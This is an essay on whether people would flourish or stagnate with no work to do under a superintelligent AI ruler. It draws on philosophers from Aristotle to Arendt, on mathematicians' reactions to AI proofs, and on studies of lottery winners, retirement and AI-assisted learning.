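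Nozick allows for exceptions in a footnote. He says it makes sense to want to be as enlightened as possible, but it would be bizarre to want to be the most enlightened person alive. He suggests that the most important things may not be suited to comparison.

Even when people compare themselves with others, they may leave machines out. Nozick's comparison group is "similar beings", and he notes that people don't feel proud of their opposable thumbs just because animals lack them. A feature that everyone shares doesn't set anyone apart, so being worse than the ruler, which is true of everyone, shouldn't lower anyone's self-esteem.

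Nozick thinks the most promising way for a society to avoid wide differences in self-esteem is for its members to value many different things, so that each person can find something to be good at. This would not help people who compared themselves with a superintelligent ruler and minded being worse, because the ruler would be best at every activity they took up.

### Chess and Go

Chess players have lived with stronger machines for decades. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, in 2016. Lee retired three years later, saying that even if he became the best human player, there was an opponent nobody could defeat.

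Lee clearly did include the machine in his comparison, but it lowered his standing more than it would most players'. A champion goes from having no superior to having one, while C, in 50th place, already knew that 49 people were better, so one more hardly changes C's position.

Lee's reaction does not seem to have been typical, at least in chess. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia, notes in *Requiem for a Field?* that competition between humans survived the arrival of stronger programs, and Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes chess as "actually thriving". The game's popularity doesn't prove that playing it well is valuable, but it is some evidence, because players have had since 1997 to notice if playing well had lost its point.

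In Quillette's *AI and the Transformation of the Human Spirit*, the philosopher Steven Hales predicts that superior machines won't make people give up, because everyone has a fairly stable level of ambition. He points out that Stephen King and J. K. Rowling still write, though they don't need the money. This shows that people may work without needing to, but neither author has had to write alongside a much better one. His cycling example is closer to the case of superior machines, because he will never ride his bicycle as fast as a motorcycle and still thinks it worth riding. He adds that sports ban performance-enhancing drugs because people want to know what humans can do unaided.

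A better machine can also give players something to learn. According to Hales, Lee said AlphaGo's strategies were inventive enough to overturn centuries of Go wisdom. A player who studies them may improve by a fixed standard while remaining just as far below the machine.

Some skills have fared worse than chess after machines surpassed people at them. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* describes a great-uncle who could multiply large numbers in his head, often faster than his nephew could with a calculator. Employers once valued this skill highly, but today it is a curiosity. However, mental arithmetic was mainly a job, whereas most people played chess for its own sake. Human calculators declined because demand for their work disappeared, so their case is weak evidence about whether being surpassed by a machine, by itself, makes a skill worth less.

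### Vallor on tasks

A person can rank below a machine at something only if both are doing the same thing. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that people who talk of "superhuman" AI assume that they are. She challenged the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". She thinks this definition makes sense only if a human being is nothing more than a versatile machine for completing tasks. She says a parent who treats playing with a child as a search for the most efficient solution is "doing it wrong". She also points out that we don't call aeroplanes or cheetahs superhuman because they travel faster than any runner.

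Part of Vallor's argument depends on AI systems having no experiences, so someone who thought the ruler was conscious could reject that part. Her point about tasks would still stand, because a parent doesn't spend an afternoon with a child to produce something that a conscious machine might produce better.

But her objection works better for some activities than for others. Chess has a winner, and a player who says that winning isn't the point has to explain why he tries so hard to win. C's music is in between, because wrong notes matter but C isn't trying to make the best recording in the world.

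Vallor is encouraged by the philosopher Albert Borgmann's 1984 account of the revival of cooking after the microwave oven. The treadmill also didn't end outdoor running. In both cases the machine was more convenient but offered a poorer experience. Neither case shows what people would do if a machine cooked better than any chef.

### Who plays the main part

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks superior minds can take something from people besides their rank. His essay *Amputation of Destiny* discusses the Culture, a rich and peaceful society in the novels of Iain M. Banks, where people live for about four hundred years and superintelligent Minds run everything important. Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Aslan musters the army and defeats the White Witch, while the four children who are supposedly the heroes of the war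 are "just along for the ride". Yudkowsky asks readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without the Minds.

He denies that this preference is envy. He believes reality is so large that minds far greater than ours already exist somewhere, and he doesn't think this should trouble anyone. He cares whether such minds are on the same playing field as people, taking over the decisions that would otherwise make up people's own story. On this view, a ruler only slightly wiser than its subjects would take away everyone's role if it ran everything, while a program that beats everyone at chess but decides nothing for them would not.

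Yudkowsky's question is a poor test of whether rank matters. A reader might prefer a Culture without Minds because people would also be needed there, or because they would be in control.

He suggests that people could gradually grow into Minds themselves, or that new people could have emotions that kept them from feeling overshadowed. One commenter replied that people would grow at different speeds, so the first person to become a Mind could make everyone else's efforts unnecessary, and it would be strange to hold her back because the others weren't ready. This is a good reply, because a human being could overshadow people as thoroughly as a machine could.

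Another commenter argued that people need the Minds to protect them from anyone who seeks power, and expected humans to keep a role through comparative advantage, the principle that a country can gain by trading with one that is worse at making everything. A third replied with an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one widget or one gadget. Together they can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, but two Minds can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. If the same resources could support either a human or another Mind, the gains from trade are not a reason to choose the human.

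Yudkowsky's complaint is most convincing when applied to history. Under the ruler, no human decides how a war ends or a disease disappears. But most people have never had a leading part in such events. They do have one in their friendships and families, and C would lose it only by constantly asking the ruler what to do, which is how Yudkowsky describes life in the Culture.

### Mathematicians in 2026

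In 2026, mathematicians began to complain of something similar. Mint's *Zero-sum game?* describes an online post in which a doctoral student warned that mathematicians were becoming spectators while AI discovered the proofs.

They had reason to worry. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that in May OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. In October OpenAI released 722 papers, though Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026) notes that it has retracted some because of mistakes.

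On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations that specialize in computer-checked mathematics certified the proof of the classical hypothesis the next day. The proof is about 17 million lines long. Alpöge had pointed the work towards a promising approach, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as writing that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

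Even the most successful mathematicians disagree about what AI means for them. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than twenty people at the field's main congress in July. Many were optimistic about their own work. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, said the way people study mathematics would change but the joy would not. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won one too, expected that AI would "very shortly" be better than professional mathematicians at what they do, and left to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

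These interviews took place before the autumn's results. After the October release, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin found 16 problems from his area on OpenAI's list. Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* quotes him as saying, "They have annihilated my field of research." Another medallist, Richard Borcherds, admits that AI is already better than he is at almost everything he does, but he expects people to keep doing mathematics, as they have kept playing chess.

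Mathematicians who plan to keep doing mathematics often say that proofs were never the main point. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Akshay Venkatesh compares his work to storytelling and regrets that mathematicians have come to see their subject as a competition. Ravi Vakil says that a model's first correct answer to a question is exciting as a milestone, while a student's is exciting because the student has learned how to think. Vakil is judging the student by her own development, so a better model doesn't make her achievement worth less.

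Mathematicians emphasised understanding before the present crisis over AI. Times Leader's *Is AI going to kill math?* quotes William Thurston, who wrote three decades ago that what people really want is usually understanding rather than a collection of answers. This counts against the suspicion that mathematicians have come to value understanding only because machines have taken the proofs, although Jordan Ellenberg did predict in 2014 that they would reclassify as "computation" whatever computers learned to do.

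The ruler might understand and explain the Riemann hypothesis better than any human, but it couldn't understand it for C. Hales makes the same point about writing when he says that a future model may write better than he does but "cannot make me a great writer".

### Being first

In mathematics, a machine can also take opportunities away from people, because only one agent can be the first to prove a theorem. Chess is different, since a machine's games leave people as many to play as before. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* recounts a recent case described by Tao, also a Fields medallist. A young mathematician named Stadlmann published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, and within days several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. Tao was relieved that she had published before the problem was "contaminated". Timothy Gowers, another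 medallist, had spent considerable time on two problems before a model solved each at its first attempt. The Decoder quotes him as calling the experience "not particularly pleasant".

Being first to prove something depends on what the machine does, not just on how good it is. C can still be first if the ruler could prove C's conjecture but hasn't, but not once the ruler has published a proof, even if C is the better mathematician.

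Some of the value of being first comes from its rewards. A young researcher needs original results to get a job, and people still argue over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denied it, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company later offered to recognize their priority on a related problem. Under a superintelligent ruler, nobody would need the job, and this part of the loss would largely disappear.

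Another part would remain for a while. Mint describes the "peculiar thrill" of knowing something that no human being has known before, and a person can still have it after a machine finds a proof, by being the first to understand it. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge himself says he intends to understand it and write it up properly.

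For some people, that may not be enough. Noahpinion quotes Kirwin Hampshire, who says that for him, learning mathematics is tied to discovery and creation. He asks whether authors would keep writing if the Library of Babel existed. This library, from a story by Jorge Luis Borges, contains every possible book. The ruler would hand over the right book, but the library would be less of a threat because it also contains every false proof, and finding the right book would be about as hard as writing it.

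Whether C would mind depends on what C wants from mathematics. The Mint article describes how its writer worked out at school how to make four equilateral triangles from six matchsticks, by building a pyramid. Countless people had solved the puzzle before, but it didn't matter to him whether he was first or last. Alberto (2026), in *Millennium Pastimes*, thinks experts would rather develop one proof fully than learn ten after the fact, because of what they would discover on the way. C can still have the satisfaction of solving a problem and the discoveries along the way by not looking at the answer. Stadlmann's kind of success also requires that nobody else has published the result.

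People who wanted to preserve that success would therefore have to rely on one another. Woit thinks mathematics may come to resemble a chess world in which everyone uses a program, whether or not they admit it. A chess player who secretly consults a machine spoils only his own games, but a mathematician who publishes a proof from the ruler spoils the problem for the whole field. Suppose fifty mathematicians agree not to ask about a certain conjecture, and each has a 99% chance of keeping the agreement in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all fifty keep it is about 60% for one year (0.99⁵⁰) and 8% for five years.

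## Arguments that freedom from work liberates or stunts people

Mathematicians will agree to leave a conjecture alone only if enough of them still want to prove it. Similarly, whether people under the ruler would live like C depends on how many of them want to do difficult things that nobody needs. Mill expected that very few would want to. Other writers expected people to flourish once they no longer had to earn a living. None of these writers had seen a whole population live without work, so each relied on a view of what makes people use their faculties.

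### Aristotle's self-moving tools

In the *Politics*, Aristotle imagines tools that work on command, or even before anyone gives the command, like the self-moving statues of Daedalus and tripods of Hephaestus in Greek legend. If shuttles could weave and plectrums play the lyre unaided, he writes, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves. He was explaining why households keep slaves, not proposing to free them. But on his account, slaves do the necessary work so that citizens can do something better, and a superintelligent ruler could do the necessary work for everyone.

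Aristotle holds that people work for the sake of leisure, as they go to war for the sake of peace. He sees leisure as time for activities worth choosing for themselves, such as music and philosophy. Necessary work uses up the time and attention that these activities need. He distinguishes leisure from amusement, which he compares to a medicine for people tired from work.

Aristotle says that states that train only for war, as Sparta did, lose their edge in peacetime like unused iron, and he blames their lawgivers for never teaching citizens to live at leisure. So he would expect people with free time to live like C only if someone had educated them for it.

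### Marx on time and fixed occupations

Karl Marx, in the third volume of *Capital*, writes that the "realm of freedom" begins only where people stop working out of necessity. He thinks they will always have to get food and shelter from nature, and that the best they can do is organize this work together, with as little effort as possible. In the rest of their time they can develop their powers as an end in itself, so the basic requirement for freedom is a shorter working day. Marx gives the example of a society that can meet its basic needs with three hours of work a day. If it adds three more hours for reserves and growth, everyone can stop after six. A less productive society that needs nine hours for basic needs would have to work twelve. A superintelligence that did all the necessary work would reduce the working day to zero in both societies.

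A shorter working day gives people time, but they may still be good at only one thing. In *The German Ideology*, Marx blames this on the division of labour. A fisherman must keep fishing or lose his livelihood. In a communist society he could hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon, rear cattle in the evening and criticize after dinner, without making any of these his occupation. Marx assumes that people already have varied interests, which the need to earn a living suppresses.

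In *Marx and Self-Realization*, Mobasser replies to critics who find the idea of many-sided people unrealistic. It is easy to imagine a scientist who plays an instrument, builds model aeroplanes and does some plumbing for the neighbours, and such people are fairly common. They usually come from certain income brackets, which suggests that others lack the money and time rather than the talent. But people with good incomes have often had a good education too, and the scientist still has a job. The example therefore doesn't show whether freedom from need would make people many-sided without a good education or a job.

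Marx also never describes a life without necessary work. He says the realm of freedom can blossom only with the realm of necessity as its basis, and he expects people to run production in common. People ruled by a superintelligence would have all the free time he hoped for but no production to run.

### Russell's tired workers

The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1932), in *In Praise of Idleness*, proposed a four-hour working day. He noticed that city people mostly had passive pleasures, such as watching films and football matches and listening to the radio, and he thought this was because work took all their active energy. He argued that if they worked less, they would again enjoy activities they took part in, as peasants had once enjoyed dancing. On this view, what people do with their free time when work has exhausted them tells us very little about what they would do if they were rested.

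Russell thought unemployment was equally poor evidence. He imagines an invention that lets pin-makers produce twice as many pins an hour, when people already have all the pins they want. A hundred pin-makers working eight hours a day could all switch to four. Instead, 50 lose their jobs and the other 50 still work eight hours. Both arrangements create the same amount of leisure, but the second makes people miserable. Unemployed people have lost their income and standing, which the ruler's subjects would not lose in the same way.

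Bertrand Russell expected at least one per cent of people to devote their spare time to work of some public importance. That is a small minority, though larger than Mill's few minds in a generation. Russell thought the rest would be kinder and less suspicious.

Russell's own account of the old leisure class counts against this optimism. He credits it with nearly everything we call civilization, but says that for one Darwin there were tens of thousands of country gentlemen who never thought about anything cleverer than fox-hunting and punishing poachers. These men were not tired from work, so tiredness can't be the only reason people fail to use their minds. Russell's answer is education, which should give people the tastes to use leisure intelligently. He may also be a little unfair to the gentlemen. Riding hard across country for twenty hours a week takes skill and courage, and a crude index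 of skill and hours would put someone who does it nearer to C than to B.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. People would then face what he called their permanent problem of how to use their freedom from economic care to live "wisely and agreeably and well".

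Keynes dreaded freedom from work. He believed that evolution had shaped people's deepest instincts for the struggle to subsist, and that society had trained them "to strive and not to enjoy". As evidence, he pointed to the many wives in well-to-do families who could no longer enjoy cooking, cleaning and mending once they didn't have to do them, but couldn't find anything they enjoyed more. He also thought that most rich people with an independent income but no duties or ties had "failed disastrously" to make good use of it. He called them an advance guard because they already had the freedom that everyone else would later gain.

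Keynes was still fairly hopeful. He thought that with more experience people would do better than the rich had, and that for a long time they should share out the remaining work. A fifteen-hour week would be enough for most of them, he thought, because the "old Adam" in us needs some work to be contented. His worry was nearly the reverse of Mill's. He thought the desire to do things outlasts the need to do them, and that people go wrong because they don't know how to satisfy that desire.

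Keynes also argues that needs people feel whatever their neighbours have, such as hunger, can be satisfied, but that the desire to be superior to others may be insatiable. The ruler could feed everyone in a village but couldn't let everyone win the singing contest. Competition might therefore keep many people practising, though Keynes hoped for gentler motives.

Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, separates Keynes's forecast of rapidly rising productivity from his forecast of a much shorter working week, which has not come true. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. This counts against Keynes's forecast about hours, but it doesn't test his fear about leisure, because most people never got the leisure.

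Keynes's fifteen-hour week and Russell's four-hour day both keep some necessary work. Russell says that the work will be "enough to make leisure delightful". Their arguments support working less better than they support not working at all.

Bostrom goes further, because his culture of leisure is meant for a society where machines do practically all the jobs. He points to historical precedents for it. A culture can do things an individual can't, such as giving a hobbyist fellow players and an audience. But people have to pass it on, and a child is unlikely to learn to love the violin from parents who never did anything difficult. Bostrom regards this problem as relatively superficial compared with deep redundancy, where even practice is pointless, but it may be harder than he thinks if Keynes is right about the rich.

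### Arendt's labourers without labour

The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1958), in *The Human Condition*, thought automation would probably empty the factories within a few decades. She noted that privileged people had always been free from labour, but she was alarmed that automation would bring this freedom to a society that no longer knew of any higher activities that would make it worth having. Even presidents and kings had come to regard their offices as jobs, and only a few solitary intellectuals thought of their work as more than making a living. No political or spiritual aristocracy was left from which other people could relearn those higher activities. She concluded that the result would be "a society of laborers without labor" and that nothing could be worse.

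Arendt accuses Marx of assuming that the power to work, like physical energy, can't be lost, so whatever people don't spend on drudgery must go into higher activities. She thinks people spend their spare time on consumption instead, and that the more time they have, the greedier their appetites become. In her view, more refined appetites would change little, because people would still only be consuming.

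She is right that free time doesn't turn into philosophy by itself. But she says the labourer *never* spends it on anything except consumption, and Mobasser's plumbing scientist is a counterexample, as is any bricklayer who sings in a choir. Her more careful claim, that a society can forget how to do things it no longer values, is also less hopeless than she suggests, because people who learned to think of everything as a job might learn to think differently. A superintelligent ruler would know what the Athenians did with their leisure and could teach it to anyone who asked. Restoring the public side of Athenian life would be harder, because citizens can't deliberate seriously about decisions the ruler has already made.

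### Wanting work, and learning to enjoy it

Marx wrote in his *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875) that in a higher phase of communism labour would become "life's prime want" as well as a means of life. This is usually a hopeful thought, because people who want to work don't need hunger to make them do it, but it is less hopeful under the ruler. People who want demanding activity can live like C and be satisfied, but the ruler has made it impossible to satisfy those who want to do something that others need.

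Scholars disagree about which of these Marx had in mind. The political theorist Jon Elster defines self-realization as the full and free use of a person's abilities, in a form that others can see. In *The Importance of Others*, Kandiyali objects that this leaves out the most important part. On Kandiyali's reading, people realize themselves by giving others the goods and services they need for their own self-realization. C satisfies Elster's definition but hardly meets Kandiyali's. Kandiyali also reports the liberal objection that not everyone wants fulfilling work. Someone might prefer two hours of dull work to four hours of fulfilling work because the shorter day leaves more time for tennis. But tennis takes skill and effort, so this person could be much more like C than A.

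Elster (1986), in *Self-Realization in Work and Politics*, also gives a reason to expect active people to be happier in the long run. The pleasure of consuming something fades with repetition, whereas using a skill becomes more rewarding with practice if the task suits the person. Chess, for example, can hold someone's interest for decades, while noughts and crosses soon becomes boring.

An invented example shows why people might still not practise. Suppose an idle evening gives someone 9 points of enjoyment at first and 0.05 points less each week. An evening with the cello gives a beginner 3 points, and 0.05 points more with each week of practice. If she starts now, the two are equal at 6 points after 60 weeks, and the cello is better from then on. After about 120 weeks, she has made up for the enjoyment she gave up. But if she thinks only about tonight, she will stay idle for 120 weeks,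 until an idle evening is also worth only 3 points. If idle evenings never fall below 4 points, perhaps because the ruler keeps inventing new amusements, she will never start.

D gets through the first 60 weeks of learning a trade because D needs the pay. On this account, necessity matters most at the beginning, and someone who has already learned the cello can keep playing even if nothing requires it. Elster's argument also casts doubt on the scores of the four lives, since B would find it hard to sustain a 9 for a lifetime.

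### The Eloi and the Machine

H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895) imagines a gloomier outcome. A traveller reaches the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, small, gentle people who live on fruit and lose interest in anything within minutes. He infers that their ancestors made life so safe that strength and intelligence were no longer useful. Later he discovers the Morlocks, who descend from workers, tend the machines underground and eat the Eloi. He thinks they have kept more initiative than the Eloi because tending even a very good machine sometimes takes thought.

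In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells, and a vast Machine brings them food, music and conversation. They distrust first-hand experience and prefer ideas about other people's ideas. None of them understands the whole Machine, and they die when it breaks down.

These stories are examples. At best, they can show that an outcome is possible and suggest what might cause it, but not that it is likely, because the author decides what happens. Banks's Culture novels describe lively, inventive people and are equally good evidence. Arendt suggested a better use for science fiction when she said it deserved more attention as a vehicle of mass feelings and desires.

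The decline in each story also depends on more than comfort. Wells needs about 800,000 years because he imagines a change in inherited ability. For that to evolve, intelligence would have to stop helping people to have children, which might not happen even under the ruler if people still found clever partners attractive. In any case, we can learn little from the story about our grandchildren. Forster's people decline faster, but their society kills infants who seem likely to grow too strong. They also have pursuits of their own, though the Machine meets all their needs. Vashti, one of the two main characters, lectures on the history of music. Her son Kuno becomes curious about the surface, trains himself to walk long distances and climbs out to see it. If we take Forster's example seriously, some people would explore without any practical reason to.

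### Motive, training or occasion

Needing to earn a living can give people a motive to use a faculty, the training that develops it, or only an occasion to use it. An apprentice carpenter who must earn a living has a reason to get up in the morning, a master who corrects his mistakes, and joints that come apart if he ignores the corrections. Once he is skilled, he has customers who give him something to build. These writers disagree mainly about which of these three things people could get some other way.

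Mill argues mainly from motive, saying that few people will think if their thinking has no outward effect. Sigmund Freud does the same in his more pessimistic books. As Harrington (1965) explains in *Statues of Daedalus*, Freud thought most people were lazy and that society would fall apart without the coercion of work. Aristotle, Arendt and Keynes worry more about training, Keynes because he thinks the motive will survive. In *The German Ideology*, Marx treats necessity as only an occasion for using one's faculties, and an unusually bad one because it confines the fisherman to fishing. Russell agrees that necessity gets in the way, but he wants schools to prepare people for leisure.

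These views lead to different predictions about people who already have an income without work, such as heirs, lottery winners, pensioners and people who receive regular cash payments.

| What necessity mainly supplies | An adult with many interests who stops needing to work | A child who grows up without need | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Soon becomes idle, like B | Develops little, like A | Some other pressure or reward |
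| Training | Stays active, like C | Lives like C if well taught, otherwise like A | Education for leisure |
| Only an occasion | Finds other demanding things to do, like C | Lives like C | Time, tools and company |

If necessity matters mainly as a motive, a large income should make people idler than a small one, and heirs with excellent tutors should do no better than heirs without. If it matters mainly as training, upbringing should make a great difference. Lottery winners who know only their old jobs should be bored, while those with several hobbies should be busy, and any decline should be worse among their grandchildren. If necessity only gives people an occasion to use their faculties, they should replace most of their working hours with other demanding activities, especially where there are clubs and workshops to join. Russell would also expect them to become more active once they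 have rested.

It is hard to use the leisured classes of the past to decide between these predictions. Their leisure depended on other people's labour, so many of them had slaves, servants or tenants to manage. Athenian citizens also sat on juries, voted on wars and then fought in them. Other people still needed them, even though they had escaped labour. Many aristocrats also spent years being educated for a life of leisure, which may explain their achievements. Under the ruler nobody would have an estate to run, and people would have that education only if somebody provided it. Keynes's rich people without duties are a closer match than the Athenians, but they lived in a society where most people worked and many despised idleness.

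We can't tell from idleness alone which view is right. Suppose 100 lottery winners are doing nothing difficult. Their town opens a workshop and an orchestra, and 20 of them join, so they had lacked only an opportunity. The town then offers free lessons, and 30 more take them, which suggests they had lacked training. The last 50 stay at home. They may lack a motive they had when they needed to work, or they may have thought about it and decided they like their lives as they are.

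## What happens to people who are freed from necessity or effort

Some people already have part of what the ruler would provide. Lottery winners and pensioners have income without work, and people who use AI can hand over the difficult part of a task. Studies of these groups can test the predictions about motive, training and occasion, although each group is free from only some of the pressures that keep people like D busy.

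### Lottery winners and their children

Lotteries hand out money by chance, so economists can compare winners of large prizes with similar players who didn't win. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) does this with Swedish records. Winners cut back on work soon after the win and kept working less for years, but the change was small. Their yearly earnings fell by roughly 1% of the prize, so someone who won a million kronor, several years' wages, earned only about 10,000 kronor less a year.

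Winners cut back much less than we would expect if people worked only because they had to. But few prizes were large enough to live on for life, so many winners still needed their jobs. They also lived in a country where most adults work and a job brings colleagues and standing as well as pay.

Keynes feared that people without economic cares would be miserable. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. The money didn't make the winners miserable, but most of them hadn't stopped working.

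Lottery winners grew up before they had the money, so they can't show what happens to people raised without need, as A was. Their children are slightly better evidence. *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (Cesarini et al., 2016) found that a parent's win made almost no difference to children's school performance or measured skills. This counts against the idea that a comfortable home by itself stunts a child, but the children still went to ordinary schools and expected to earn a living.

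### A thousand dollars a month

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial by the American non-profit OpenResearch. The trial gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Recipients of the larger sum worked one to two hours a week less than the others and spent most of the freed time on leisure. The researchers found no clear improvement in the quality of their jobs and little sign of extra training, except perhaps more education among the youngest.

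These results don't support the expectation that free time turns into self-development, but the trial freed only about nine to seventeen minutes a day, which is little time to learn a difficult skill. "Leisure" also covers both watching television and playing in a string quartet, so the result doesn't show whether people moved towards B's life or C's. Participants also knew that the payments would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep their jobs.

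### Retirement and memory

Retired people have far more free time than the people in the trial, and many never work again. In *Mental Retirement* (2010), Rohwedder and Willis compared people in their early sixties in the United States, England and eleven other European countries. They used a memory test in which people recall a list of ten words immediately and again a few minutes later, for a maximum score of 20. Scores were lower in countries where more people of that age had retired.

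People whose memory is failing may retire sooner, which could explain why retirees score lower on memory tests. To account for this, Rohwedder and Willis used differences in pension rules, which push people into retirement at different ages whatever the state of their memory. They estimated that retirement lowers the score by nearly five points. Part of this very large effect may come from differences in schooling. Bingley and Martinello (2013) showed that the countries with earlier pension ages also had less educated older people, who tend to do worse on such tests anyway.

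Coe, von Gaudecker and colleagues (2012) compared workers within the United States, using temporary employer offers that encouraged some of them to retire early. They found no clear harm to white-collar workers, and blue-collar workers may even have improved. That would fit Russell's view that exhausting work leaves people with no energy to use their minds.

The evidence on whether retirement harms memory is therefore mixed. Even the most pessimistic estimate is based on how well people recall word lists, so it doesn't show that retired people become worse at forming aims or making decisions. The people studied were also in their sixties, and people in their twenties may respond to idleness differently.

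### Marienthal

In all the other studies, the people who stopped working had neighbours who still worked. Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna, is an exception. Its textile factory closed around 1930, leaving about three-quarters of its 478 families with nobody in regular work. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel studied the village with colleagues and published *Marienthal* in 1933.

The villagers had more free time than ever and did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by nearly half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging. Men who kept diaries could hardly say how they had spent the day. The researchers timed people on the main street and found that the men walked more slowly than the women and stopped more often. The women had lost their wages too, but they still had households to run.

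This supports Mill less strongly than it seems to, because the families were also very poor. They lived on relief payments that barely covered food and would eventually run out. The men had lost their standing along with their pay, and didn't know when either would return. A superintelligent ruler would remove the poverty and the worry, and nobody would be ashamed of not having a job if no one had one.

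Poverty doesn't explain everything, though. Borrowing a book cost nothing, so a lack of money could reduce reading only indirectly, through worry or low spirits. The villagers had also lost a timetable, daily company and a common purpose. Jahoda later argued that employment provides all three without anyone intending it. The ruler's subjects would have plenty of money but might have to find these things for themselves.

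### Learning with the answer close at hand

Studies of income measure how much people work and how they feel, but seldom what they can do. Trials with AI assistants test ability directly. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes losing a skill, as the guide who forgot the hills did, from "upskilling inhibition", where a person never acquires the skill because a machine did the work. The child who never learned to read the land is an example of failing to acquire a skill.

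Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a skill while an AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without help. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

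The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had more practice at this because they had made more errors and had to correct them. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

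The pilot studies also matter for C, who has to resist asking the ruler. In one pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in a second pilot, where the researchers warned them more explicitly. These were paid crowd workers who probably wanted to finish quickly, whereas C plays music for its own sake. But the pilots suggest that people who don't care much about an activity find it hard to keep a rule against asking for help.

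*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger online trials. Participants practised on fractions or reading questions, some with an AI that would give the answer immediately. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone three more questions.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved without help: AI group, others | Skipped: AI group, others |
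|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the harm. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. As a result, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second trial they tested everyone beforehand instead, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

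People don't forget fractions in ten minutes, but those without AI had just practised, while many of the others had only read out a machine's answers. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels slow and tiresome. If so, each request for help makes the next one more tempting. The beginner at the cello would then face a worse choice, because the ruler's instant music would make her early practice seem even less rewarding.

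Participants received the same pay whether they answered correctly, answered wrongly or skipped. This is a weakness in a study of schoolwork, because pupils usually have some reason to try, but it makes the trials more relevant to life under the ruler, where giving up on a problem would also bring no penalty.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the tests followed immediately. Studies in schools and universities cover longer periods. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students did better in practice, but on a later exam without the AI they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial by Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting losses.

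### When AI help doesn't harm learning

Bastani's trial also included an AI tutor that gave hints designed with teachers instead of just giving answers. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that this largely removed the harm. In the second fractions trial, people who said they had asked the AI for hints solved 76% of the final problems, about the same as people who had no AI. Those who said they had asked for answers solved 65%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between the two versions of Bastani's AI, because people chose what to ask for.

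In these cases good design prevented a loss, but the students learned no more than they would have without AI. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging trial at Harvard, in which physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than in a well-taught class. The researchers tested them soon after each lesson, so the trial doesn't show how long the advantage lasted.

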